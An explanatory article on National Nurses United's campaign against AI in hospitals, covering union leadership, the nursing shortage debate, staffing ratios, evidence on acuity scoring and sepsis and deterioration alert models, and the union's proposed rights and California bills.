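# National Nurses United and its campaign over AI in hospitals

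## The union, its leaders and the dispute over nurse staffing

National Nurses United (NNU) is the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, with more than 225,000 members. It was among the first American unions to oppose how employers use artificial intelligence. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, contrasts NNU with the many unions that accept AI in the workplace but want a say in how it is introduced. NNU objects to how hospitals have deployed AI so far, but does not rule out that some AI could help nurses. A much older dispute over how many patients one nurse should have to look after underlies the campaign and many of the union's complaints about software.

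### Who runs the union

NNU is a national union made up of state and regional unions. It formed in 2009, when the California Nurses Association/National Nurses Organizing Committee (CNA) merged with the United American Nurses and the Massachusetts Nurses Association. McKnight's, a trade publication, put the new union's membership at 150,000. The New York State Nurses Association joined in 2022. According to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, joining also brought the New York nurses into the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The other affiliates today are CNA and the nurses' associations of Michigan, Minnesota and the District of Columbia.

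CNA is the largest affiliate. The union's press releases put its membership at more than 100,000, while National Nurses United's *RNs In Motion*, a magazine for members, gives more than 130,000 nurses in nearly 300 hospitals. Either figure makes CNA roughly half of NNU. CNA also bargains for nurses at Kaiser Permanente, the California-based health system that has been the main target of the union's AI protests.

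The presidents and the executive director speak for the union. CNA and NNU each have four presidents at a time, all of them elected registered nurses. CNA members vote every three years for a board and for convention delegates, and they also choose delegates to the NNU convention, which elects the national officers. The board appoints the executive director, who leads the organisation full time, and the same person has held the post at CNA and NNU at the same time. The director need not be a nurse, and RoseAnn DeMoro, who built CNA up from 17,000 members in 1992 and retired in 2018, was not.

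DeMoro's successor, Bonnie Castillo, worked as a critical care nurse in Sacramento for about 14 years, began volunteering for the union in 1996 and left nursing in 1998 to join its staff, according to California Healthline's *Longtime 'Fighter' Lands Top Spot In Powerful Nurses Union*. She cited staffing as her reason: nurses wanted more colleagues on the ward, while administrators "were constantly watching the bottom line." Castillo later ran the union's legislative work and then its nursing practice and safety programmes, according to National Nurses United's *Transformative NNU Leader RoseAnn DeMoro Retiring*, and became executive director in March 2018. In 2023 she presented the union's position on AI to the US Senate.

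Puneet Maharaj took over in 2025. CNA announced the appointment first, followed by NNU. According to National Nurses United's official biography, *Puneet Maharaj*, the appointment came in July, and Maharaj had already worked for the union as a labour representative for Kaiser nurses from 2012, as director of the public sector division from 2020, and then as head of political work, first in California and later nationally.

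Maharaj's remarks on AI treat it as a threat to jobs more than as a clinical problem. National Nurses United's *NNU's Puneet Maharaj is Appointed to AFL-CIO Executive Council* records that Maharaj, on joining the council, accused the Trump administration and "corporate billionaires" of trying to "replace us with artificial intelligence". CNA's four presidents had already made the charge in nearly the same words in the California Nurses Association's *CNA/NNOC Welcomes New Executive Director Puneet Maharaj*. *Nurses for the People*, Maharaj's (2025) first column for the union's magazine, discusses Medicaid cuts and immigration raids but not AI. It also praises the nurses' "refusal to ever enter into labor management partnerships". That refusal is probably a large reason why NNU pickets over AI where other unions ask for a seat on the committee.

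The union's arguments from bedside nursing experience come mainly from its presidents. Cathy Kennedy, who worked at Kaiser and retired after 46 years as a nurse, is the most prominent of them on AI. She sits on NNU's council for the 2024–2027 term with Jamie Brown of Michigan, Nancy Hagans of New York and Mary Turner of Minnesota. Deborah Burger, one of the three co-presidents in 2009, spoke for the union on AI in the campaign's earlier years but is no longer on the council. Kennedy was also a president of CNA, with Cokie Giles, Michelle Gutierrez Vo and Sandy Reding, for the term that ran from October 2023 to 2026. Reding spoke for the union in September 2026 when the California legislature passed two AI bills it had sponsored.

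### From electronic charts to predictions

Kennedy dates the union's suspicion of algorithms to the early 2000s. In 2004 Kaiser's California hospitals introduced an electronic health record (EHR), a digital version of the patient's chart, with the software company Epic Systems. Nurses found it useful for handoffs, when a nurse passes a patient and the information needed for their care to the next shift. Mills Rodrigo reports that Kennedy and other members objected to the record replacing conversation between nurses. They also objected to the system analysing what staff had entered and using it to make decisions otherwise left to staff, such as when a patient goes home or how many nurses a shift needs.

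Nobody marketed those records as AI at the time. Kennedy is looking back over two decades, and a union officer has some reason to say that a current campaign has a long history. But the connection has a factual basis. Hospitals have been adding AI to the same record systems, mostly to predict how a patient's condition will develop, and Epic advertises that it has embedded AI throughout its software.

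Such tools are generally called clinical decision support, which is software that analyses patient data and gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations. A clinician's decision to depart from a recommendation is called an override. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* describes four uses that nurses meet on the ward and gives an objection to each.

Acuity scoring affects staffing most directly. Acuity means how ill or fragile a patient is, and the software estimates it from the chart so that managers can decide how many nurses to schedule and which patients each one takes. The estimate depends on nurses recording their observations as they work, which the union says is rarely possible. If so, the score will tend to be least reliable on the busiest wards, where nurses fall furthest behind with their notes. The union blames these scores for unsafe patient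 loads and for shifts that managers lengthen or cut at short notice.

Clinical prediction software takes readings from monitors, cameras, microphones and other sensors and raises an alert when a patient seems to be getting worse. The union complains that the software misses real deterioration and raises false alarms that pull nurses away from other patients. With remote monitoring, the sensors stay with the patient, sometimes at home, and a nurse or technician elsewhere sees the readings only if an algorithm flags them. NNU objects to this largely on economic grounds, because it expects hospitals to shift care to cheaper and less skilled workers.

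Automated charting programs write notes, care plans and handoff reports. Nurses used to write the care plans from their own assessments, and the union says the automated versions can lose important details. It also fears that hospitals will use the same technology for what specialists call automated worker surveillance and management, in which systems monitor workers and inform decisions about their assignments, pace or evaluation. These descriptions come from an opponent of the technology, and the union's main evidence for them is a 2024 survey of its own members.

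### Is there a nursing shortage?

Much of the case for using AI in nursing depends on the claim that there are too few nurses. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, have both promoted AI nurses for areas that lack human ones. Mills Rodrigo notes that the chipmaker Nvidia and the company Hippocratic AI offered a virtual nurse at $9 an hour, when a registered nurse earns roughly $40. Such a product fills a gap if nurses are scarce, but if there are plenty who won't work under present conditions, it lets hospitals avoid fixing those conditions.

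Hospitals and nursing schools cite figures as evidence of a shortage. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Shortage factsheet* cites a 2026 industry report that found 8.6% of registered nurse posts in acute care vacant, down from 9.6% in 2024. Hospitals lost 17.6% of their nurses in a year and took 56 to 102 days to recruit an experienced one. In *HRSA predicts nursing shortage through 2037*, AONL told the hospital nurse leaders it represents about an earlier federal forecast of a 10% national shortage in 2027.

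In *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026), National Nurses United replies that the country is short only of nurses willing to accept the conditions hospitals offer. In May 2025, state boards counted 4.91 million active registered nurse licences, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.76 million registered nurses in work, leaving about 1.15 million people who hold a licence but don't work as nurses. The supply of new nurses has also grown, with 192,915 US-educated candidates passing the licensing exam at the first attempt in 2025, up from 157,206 in 2016.

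The latest federal forecast, *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), does show a shortage, but it is shrinking and very uneven. The shortage below is in full-time posts.

| Year | Gap between demand and supply | Shortage, national | Shortage, rural areas | Shortage, metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 267,330 | 8% | 24% | 5% |
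| 2033 | 204,690 | 6% | 18% | 4% |
| 2038 | 108,960 | 3% | 11% | 2% |

So the unqualified claim that there is no shortage is wrong, especially in rural areas. The national figure also understates the problem, because surpluses in some states offset shortages in others. The ten worst-off states are projected to be short about 208,600 full-time nurses in 2038, nearly double the national gap.

But the forecast does not refute the union's main point either. HRSA assumes that nurses will keep leaving the profession and staying out of it at the same rates as in the past. The union says hospitals could change those rates. By the union's count, the 2028 gap would close if somewhat fewer than one in four of the 1.15 million nurses came back full time where they were needed.

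When National Nurses United released its number, it said it wanted employers and lawmakers to concentrate on bringing "these 1.15 million nurses" back. The union reached that number by subtraction, so it doesn't show how many would return. It includes nurses who quit in exhaustion, but also those who retired happily and kept their licences current, or who moved into another career. Surveys suggest that the pool of likely returners is smaller. In research from New York and Illinois that the union cites, covering nearly 8,000 nurses who had left health care, 59% of the retired nurses said they had planned their retirement. The union reasonably stresses the other 41%, but those who planned to retire are unlikely to return for a better rota. A 2024 survey by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which Becker's Hospital Review reported in *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand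 to swell*, likewise found that 22% of nurses expected to retire within five years and 18% expected to leave for other reasons, mainly stress and burnout.

The evidence from nurses who left hospital jobs more recently is considerably better for the union. Researchers writing in the JAMA Network journals in February 2026 analysed answers from more than 4,000 nurses in ten states who had left a hospital post in the previous five years and were retired, out of work or working outside health care. Adequate staffing was the most common choice among things that would make them more likely to return, selected by 65%. In 132 Pennsylvania hospitals, the share of nurses who said there were too few staff for the work rose from 56.9% before the pandemic to 67.4% after it.

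### The case for fixed ratios

The union wants a legal limit on the number of patients per nurse. The limit would apply regardless of acuity scores, which is part of its appeal to nurses who distrust them. In 2004, California became the first state to require minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its hospitals. In March 2023, NNU backed bills in Congress that would set limits nationwide.

Research on patient deaths is the strongest part of the union's case for staffing ratios. National Nurses United cites a 2010 study in *Health Services Research* which estimated that California's ratios would have meant nearly 14% fewer surgical deaths in New Jersey and more than 10% fewer in Pennsylvania. A 2021 study in *Medical Care* estimated that New York could have saved at least 4,370 lives over two years among Medicare patients alone. Researchers projected these figures from how deaths vary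 with staffing across hospitals. Hospitals with more nurses per patient may also be richer or better run, which could explain some of the difference in deaths, so the finding that better staffing reduces deaths is more reliable than the exact totals.

The evidence on nurse retention is more mixed than the union acknowledges. A 2025 study of more than 14,000 nurses in four states found less burnout and less intention to quit in California, and attributed this partly to safer staffing. An older comparison put yearly turnover at 3.2% in California, 8.7% in New York, 16.2% in Florida and 21.9% in Texas. The union says this comparison also showed fewer vacancies in California than in the other three states, but its own figures give a vacancy rate of 6.9% in California and 5.9% in New York.

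California also has the largest shortage of any state in the federal forecast for 2038, at 22%, or 84,750 full-time nurses. That is awkward for a campaign that presents the state as the model, but it doesn't prove that ratios drive nurses away. A law that requires more nurses per patient raises the number a state needs, so California could retain nurses better than Texas does and still have too few.

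## What nurses say hospital algorithms get wrong, and the evidence

Fixed ratios would matter less if hospital software could reliably estimate how much nursing each ward needs. NNU bases its complaints about acuity scores, alerts and automated handoffs on its 2024 survey and individual nurses' accounts. Two of the disputed tools have also been studied in published research, which supports some of the complaints much better than others.

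### The union's 2024 survey

More than 2,300 registered nurses, all members of National Nurses United (NNU), answered the survey between 18 January and 4 March 2024. Several of the percentages NNU published are based only on nurses whose hospital uses a particular tool, and are lower when calculated across all respondents.

| What nurses reported | Share | Share of whom | Share of all respondents |
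|---|---|---|---|
| They don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when it introduces AI | 60% | All respondents | 60% |
| Their employer uses an algorithm to score acuity | 50% | All respondents | 50% |
| The acuity score doesn't match their own assessment | 69% | Nurses with acuity algorithms | About 35% |
| A computer generates their handoffs | 12% | All respondents | 12% |
| The automated handoff doesn't match their own assessment | 48% | Nurses with automated handoffs | About 6% |
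| They can't change the software's assessments, such as pain scores | 29% | Nurses in facilities with devices that capture images and sound | Not published |
| They can't change a score for a patient's likely outcome, complications or discharge | 40% | Nurses in facilities with such scores | Not published |

The union has not always kept these distinctions. In *Risky Business*, an article for the union's magazine, Hwang (2024) wrote that about two-thirds of nurses saw a mismatch in acuity scores, but about a third of all respondents reported one.

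When a nurse's assessment and the software's score didn't match, nobody checked the patient's chart to see which was more accurate. The published result also doesn't separate scores that were too low from scores that were too high, so the 69% figure can't confirm Cathy Kennedy's claim that the scores come out too low, though her claim fits what other nurses describe.

The figures on nurses' ability to change scores are the union's best evidence for its demand for a legal right to override them. But they measure something slightly different, because a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to ignore it when caring for the patient. A score that bedside staff can't correct does the most harm where managers act on it without asking them, as the union says managers do with staffing.

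The 60% who distrust their employer may have reasons beyond software. Michelle Mahon, the union's assistant director of nursing practice, traced the distrust to the pandemic, when hospitals ran short of staff and supplies.

The survey's percentages cannot be generalised to American nurses, or even to NNU's members. The respondents were about 1% of the membership, and the union's press release gives neither a sampling method nor a response rate. Nurses with a grievance about software also had more reason to answer. The survey does show that several hundred nurses in unionised hospitals disagree with the acuity scores their employers use.

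### How late charting can cost the next shift a nurse

The union's most serious charge is that acuity software makes short staffing worse. In Hwang's account, the system reads nurses' charts every four to five hours and predicts how many staff the next shift needs. On a short-staffed ward, nurses see to their patients first and write the notes later. If the notes are missing when the system runs, the patients look less ill than they are and the score drops. A manager who follows the score then schedules fewer nurses. The next shift has more work per nurse, falls further behind with its notes and produces another low score. Kennedy calls this a "vicious cycle". A nurse quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024) also warned that late charting could leave the next shift short.

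This is plausible, but several things have to go wrong together. The nurse's notes must still be unfinished when the system next runs, and the manager must trust the score over the nurse in charge of the ward. In California, where most of the nurses who describe the problem work, the law sets minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, so a low score can reduce staffing only to that minimum. The union relies on testimony, but hospitals could test the claim with data they already hold, by comparing when nurses entered their notes with staffing on the following shift.

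Nurses also complain that the score leaves out some of their work, however promptly they chart. Nurses at Kaiser say Epic's software gives too little credit for continuous bladder irrigation and immunoglobulin infusions, both of which require a nurse to return to the room repeatedly. Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer at Kaiser's Oakland hospital, points to the hours spent preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before the child arrives. Deb Quinto Capistrano, at Kaiser in San Francisco, teaches patients about their condition throughout their stay but gets credit for it only once a discharge is under way.

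These complaints are easier to believe than the claim about a feedback loop, because they are specific and a hospital could check each one in an afternoon. They are also easier to fix, since a hospital could give the missing tasks more weight. If the nurses are right, the software underestimates the work even on a fully staffed ward.

Some of the blame belongs to managers. Allysha Shin works at the University of Southern California's Keck hospital, in a neurological intensive care unit that can take six to eight new patients in one shift. After the hospital adopted an acuity system called Clairvia, the unit began losing hours for the extra nurses who help with such arrivals. Managers replied that they would staff only for the patients already there, a policy that better software wouldn't change.

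### Automated handoffs

Of the roughly 2,300 nurses in the survey, only about 130 reported automated handoffs that didn't match their own assessment. The union's evidence on handoffs comes mostly from one hospital, University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing, where the record system pulls sections of the chart into a report and the nurse handing over a patient doesn't have to speak to the nurse taking over.

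Jeff Breslin, a nurse there for 29 years and an NNU vice president, has seen reports that left out a Covid-19 infection or a badly weakened immune system. One report omitted a drug that a colleague had recorded in an unexpected part of the chart. Breslin searched for it only because patients with that condition normally receive certain drugs, and said the next dose could have been harmful otherwise. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Castillo (2023) told senators that omissions at a Michigan hospital had exposed nurses to Covid-19 and put patients with weak immune systems on Covid or flu wards. She added that automated transfers had sent patients to the wrong level of care, or to a room without the nurse knowing.

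Such errors are dangerous, and a short conversation would probably have prevented several of them. But nurses also forget things in conversation. Castillo herself called transfers one of the most dangerous points in a patient's care, and the union has no figures comparing errors in automated and spoken reports. Breslin's near miss with the drug began when a person wrote in the wrong place. The hospital replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’* with a general promise to keep "human connections" at the centre of its use of technology.

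Castillo's gravest example doesn't fit her argument well. She listed at least four deaths in the veterans' health system among the harms of automated worker surveillance and management, but she linked those deaths to errors in an EHR made by Cerner. Those errors are a good reason to distrust a hospital's record system, but they aren't evidence about algorithms that manage nurses.

### The Epic sepsis model

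Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in hospital has it. Epic's model uses each patient's chart to calculate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when that risk passes a threshold. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told Hwang that it flags patients who are very unlikely to have sepsis and misses patients who have it: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off."

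Research on the model's first version supports what she says. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

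Epic had reported 76% to 83% on the same measure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to recognise sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after treatment had begun, which removed much of the apparent accuracy.

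NNU has miscited this research since 2023. Castillo's statement gives the 67% figure, then attributes to the same study the conclusion that the model seems to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". The figure comes from the Michigan study, but the quotation comes from *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023), which covered five hospitals in North Carolina. Hwang repeated the mistake, and Becker's Hospital Review passed it on.

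Schertz and colleagues found that the model missed only 15% of cases over a whole stay, at a higher threshold than Michigan's. But it flagged just 20% of confirmed cases before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, and when its score did reach the threshold, this was typically 68 minutes after the order. An old bedside checklist of abnormal signs flagged 43% before the order, though it also raised more false alarms. A correct citation would have supported the union's case as well as the mistaken one did, since an alert that arrives after the antibiotics is of little use.

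Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. The table lists two large 2026 studies of that version alongside the older studies. The studies define sepsis differently and use different thresholds, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Hospitals and period | Version | Stays or visits | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
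| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Five in North Carolina, 2019–20 | 1 | 60,507 | 85% over the stay, 20% before clinicians acted | About 8% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 227,091 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 198,494 | 82% | 11% |

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of the model on the same patients in four health systems. The new version did better at every site. When it was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, which resolves much of the complaint about lateness. But staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour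 of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, doctors did not see the model's alerts, so the alerts could not influence the decisions that helped define a sepsis case. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that staff would have to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. At every alert threshold, at least half of the alerts were wrong. The model performed best in the emergency department, worse on the wards and worst in intensive care.

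Beebe was therefore right that the first version missed patients. The problem was probably worse in her specialty, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports weaker results in hospitals with more cancer patients. The second version handles missed and late cases much better than false alarms. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

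More accurate predictions might still not save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study linking Epic's model to fewer deaths, a before-and-after comparison they consider highly prone to bias.

Beebe has raised similar objections to BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis introduced on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that its alerts flagged changes in vital signs but did not show what had changed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI*, when Beebe complained in 2024 about false alarms from a monitoring tool, a hospital spokesperson accused her of "fear-mongering" and said the technology would not take jobs. The reported response did not address her complaint about accuracy.

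### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser has the best evidence of any hospital system in this dispute. Its Advance Alert Monitor runs in all 21 of its Northern California hospitals. Every hour, it uses laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and similar data from the electronic health record to estimate each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%.

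The alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, not to the nurse at the bedside. The remote nurse reviews the chart and, if the danger looks real, calls a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The doctor may then move the patient to intensive care or, for someone near death, bring in palliative care. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by the federal agency for health care quality, reports that Kaiser dedicated 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to the rapid-response role, the number needed to keep one on duty around the clock.

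In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues measured the programme's results as Kaiser extended it to 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 stays in which a patient triggered a live alert with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered one if the system had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjusting for age, severity of illness and other differences, they found that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. They estimated that it avoided 520 deaths a year, with a margin of error from 209 to 831. Patients who triggered no alert fared no worse, so the extra attention doesn't seem to have come at their expense.

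This is strong evidence that something Kaiser did saved lives, but weaker evidence that the algorithm did. Kaiser didn't assign patients at random, and nearly all the researchers worked there. They found no consistent change in treatment that could explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. In an earlier, smaller randomised trial elsewhere, similar alerts shortened hospital stays without reducing deaths. Kaiser Permanente (2022) omitted this caution when it told the public that the system was "responsible for preventing" the 520 deaths a year.

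Nurses describe the tool as much less impressive. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, told Hwang that following up on false alerts could take nearly an hour. Mitchell finds the sickest patients by asking other nurses whom they are worried about. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a CNA president, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that nurses had reported inaccurate alarms and said the system had failed to flag some patients.

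The study gives good reason to believe the nurses. At Kaiser's threshold, the model catches 49% of the patients who deteriorate. A patient who only just triggers an alert has roughly an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, so about eleven in twelve such alerts will look false to the nurse who responds. Kaiser deliberately accepted that rate and shielded ward staff from it. Such a programme can still save hundreds of lives a year, provided nobody takes a missing alert as proof that a patient is safe. Mitchell worries that staff do take it as proof.

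Kaiser can argue from the result that the model sends nurses to patients they might not have reached in time, while the union can argue that the programme depends on experienced nurses with no other patients to look after, which is close to what it has been asking for all along. Nobody has measured how much the model and the nurses each contribute.

### Surveys of other nurses

Nurses outside NNU are also wary of AI, but less hostile than its rallies suggest. Nursing Catalyst's *What RNs Think about AI*, written for hospital executives, surveyed 403 bedside nurses in summer 2024 about automating some nursing work with AI. Of these nurses, 28% supported the idea, 38% opposed it, and 34% took neither side. Only 9% thought AI could help keep staffing safe. The most common worry, shared by 73%, was the quality of patient care, and 55% feared AI would replace bedside clinicians.

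Union members and other nurses were equally likely to support AI, at 28%. That counts against the idea that unions create the discontent, but with 403 respondents the survey could easily have missed a gap of several points, and equal support doesn't rule out stronger opposition among union members. Nursing Catalyst also found that support rose to 52% after nurses read facts about workloads, shortages and results from AI projects, and took this as a sign that nurses lack information. But the researchers chose those facts, and the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted.

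The nurses' preferences match NNU's complaints quite closely. They most wanted software that turns speech into notes, and least wanted software that recommends schedules. Sepsis alerts came third, so nurses do want the kind of help Epic's model is meant to give. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, covers more than 500 nurses and likewise reports strong belief in AI's potential. Nearly 65% said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier, but McKinsey concluded that the tools had so far changed little in how hospitals deliver care.

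*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is much closer to the union's view. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published it in November. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and used a workshop to refine a list of the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day. They describe a fictional nurse, based on these accounts, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI tool in one night shift and can't find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. They then examine three products in depth: Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients, and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals are bringing in such tools hastily and almost covertly, and that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

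Focus groups can identify problems, but the work doesn't show how common these experiences are. It also isn't fully independent of the union, since Wells and Park cite NNU's 2024 survey to support their claims. Their more useful point is that accuracy is too narrow a test. Kaiser's telephone advice nurses, for example, object to AI that monitors their work. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), one nurse said she had begun to worry about being disciplined for going off script. Such monitoring could lead her to say less to patients even if the software scored every call correctly.

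## The bill of rights on AI and the laws the union wants

National Nurses United set out its demands in April 2024 in a two-page document, the *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights*, which lists seven rights. The demands go well beyond making algorithms more accurate, which would do little for a nurse who fears discipline for departing from a script.

| Right | What it would require of a hospital |
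|---|---|
| In-person care | Provide care in person by licensed professionals, and avoid technology that displaces staff or erodes their skills |
| Safety | Use new technology only after mandatory testing and approval, with a regulator monitoring it afterwards, and keep enough staff regardless |
| Privacy | Obtain opt-in consent before collecting data on patients or nurses, collect less of it and make no profit from it |
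| Transparency | Tell patients and staff what data it collects and why, and show them the research behind the software's recommendations |
| Professional judgment | Let clinicians override software when that is clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline |
| Autonomy | Let patients and workers refuse data collection and surveillance, and obtain opt-in consent before using AI to diagnose or treat |
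| Collective advocacy | Bargain with the union over whether and how to use a technology before choosing it |

The bill of rights is a set of principles with no legal force. It sets no penalties and doesn't name the regulator it calls for. Parts of it would need rewriting before they could become law. For example, it defines automated worker surveillance and management partly by motive, as technology that serves to lower labour costs and stop union organising. A court would have to establish why a hospital bought a system before deciding whether the rule applied.

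The consent rules would probably disrupt hospitals most. Kaiser's early-warning software reads every ward patient's chart each hour. Under an opt-in rule, it could read only the charts of patients who had agreed, and some of the sickest arrive too confused to consent. Refusals could also hurt nurses. If an acuity system had no data on several patients, it would underestimate the work on their ward, which nurses say such systems already do.

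### Castillo's four recommendations to the Senate

Castillo had asked Congress for much of this on 1 November 2023, in her written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators collected advice on AI legislation.

Her first recommendation was to require developers and health care providers to show, before deployment, that a technology is safe and effective for the particular patients it will be used on and for the staff who will work with it. Patients would have to give informed consent. Developers, employers "and other end users" would be liable for harm. The last phrase is careless wording for a nurses' union, because nurses are end users too.

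The second combined privacy with the right to override software. Castillo wanted Congress to ban the use of patient data without consent, even with names removed, because companies can often work out whose data it is. She also wanted a ban on contract clauses that stop users from discussing a product's faults in public. She argued for a legal right to override because, she wrote, hospitals and software companies restrict how far clinicians can understand or control the software, yet say clinicians are liable for harm since they are free to override it. For nurses, the right would include deciding how many staff a ward needs.

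Castillo did not think consent and overrides would be enough. Her third recommendation was a legal right to bargain over an employer's decision to adopt AI, as well as over its effects. The federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid would make such bargaining a condition of participation for hospitals with unions. Hospitals must meet these conditions to be paid for treating patients in the two programmes, and few could survive without that money. This makes the proposal her most forceful, though it would not directly help nurses without a union.

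The last recommendation would limit surveillance. Employers could not track workers off duty, monitor their personal devices, or discipline anyone based on data gathered through AI surveillance. Congress would also restrict the collection of biometric data and data on workers' emotional states.

### Should proof come first?

Castillo based these demands on the precautionary principle, under which whoever introduces something that might cause harm must first show that it is safe, even while the science is unsettled. Epic's sepsis model is a good argument for this principle. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at one of them. A hospital can find such a failure with little risk to patients by running the software on its own records and hiding the alerts from staff.

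Whether a tool saves lives is much harder to establish in advance. Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor is the difficult case for the union. Researchers estimated that it prevents 520 deaths a year, but they could do so only because Kaiser was already using it on patients. Castillo wanted employers to prove that technologies are safe and effective "before they are tested on human beings". Taken literally, that would have ruled out the research behind the estimate. New drugs couldn't meet the standard either, since companies have to test them on people to learn whether they work. If the Kaiser estimate is even roughly right, more patients would have died with each year of delay.

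The bill of rights has a more workable version, in which products are tested and approved before they go on the market and monitored afterwards. This is close to how governments regulate drugs, and it leaves room for trials. Castillo may have meant only this.

The union's texts contain two replies to the argument about delay. Castillo says it is "unacceptable to sacrifice any human life in the name of technological innovation". This is a fair objection to a reckless launch, but it doesn't address the deaths that waiting may cause. The bill of rights contains a better reply, that technology is no substitute for adequate staffing. A hospital that wants fewer deaths can hire more nurses now, and the evidence that this works is stronger than the evidence for most algorithms. But a hospital can do both, so this reply supports hiring nurses without justifying a delay in giving them a tool that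 helps.

The first recommendation requires proof but also includes the claim that "no AI can be sufficiently fine-tuned" to predict the right diagnosis, treatment or outlook for an individual patient. If that were the standard, no evidence could meet it, and the requirement for proof would amount to a ban.

The statement suggests a way to reconcile the two halves of the recommendation, because the proof it describes concerns a "specific patient population". A regulator could approve a tool on evidence about a whole group, and a nurse could override it when a patient doesn't fit. Clinicians already use drugs and treatment guidelines this way, and the union's case for fixed staffing ratios likewise relies on death rates across many hospitals. On this reading, the remark about individual patients is a reason to protect overrides, but not to distrust AI in particular.

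The American Nurses Association, the profession's main national body, called in 2026 for nurse-led guardrails on AI. This approach largely assumes that hospitals will adopt the technology and asks that nurses set the conditions. NNU wants those conditions too, but it also wants the power to refuse AI, so it insists on bargaining before a hospital has chosen a product. The association's 2022 position statement on AI holds nurses accountable for their practice even when the technology fails, whereas NNU wants the law to hold developers and employers responsible.

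### California: one nurses' bill signed, one vetoed

Congress did not enact Castillo's recommendations. The union has had more success in California, though not at first. In 2025 the legislature failed to pass AB 1018, which would have regulated automated systems that make or shape important decisions about people, including those about jobs and health care. It did pass SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. HR Dive, a trade publication, counted the bill among the year's most notable workplace bills.

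Unions returned in 2026 with nine AI bills and told Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, that his decisions on the bills would affect their support for him. They won seven of the nine on 30 September, the last day for him to act, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The headline of an earlier version, still available as Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), fits the outcome for nurses better because both vetoed bills concerned health care.

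Newsom acted on four bills about AI in patient care that day. CNA sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575 with the state labour federation.

| Bill | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment; AI may not independently do work reserved for licensed staff | Signed |
| SB 503 | Developers and health facilities must look for biased effects in clinical software and reduce them | Signed |
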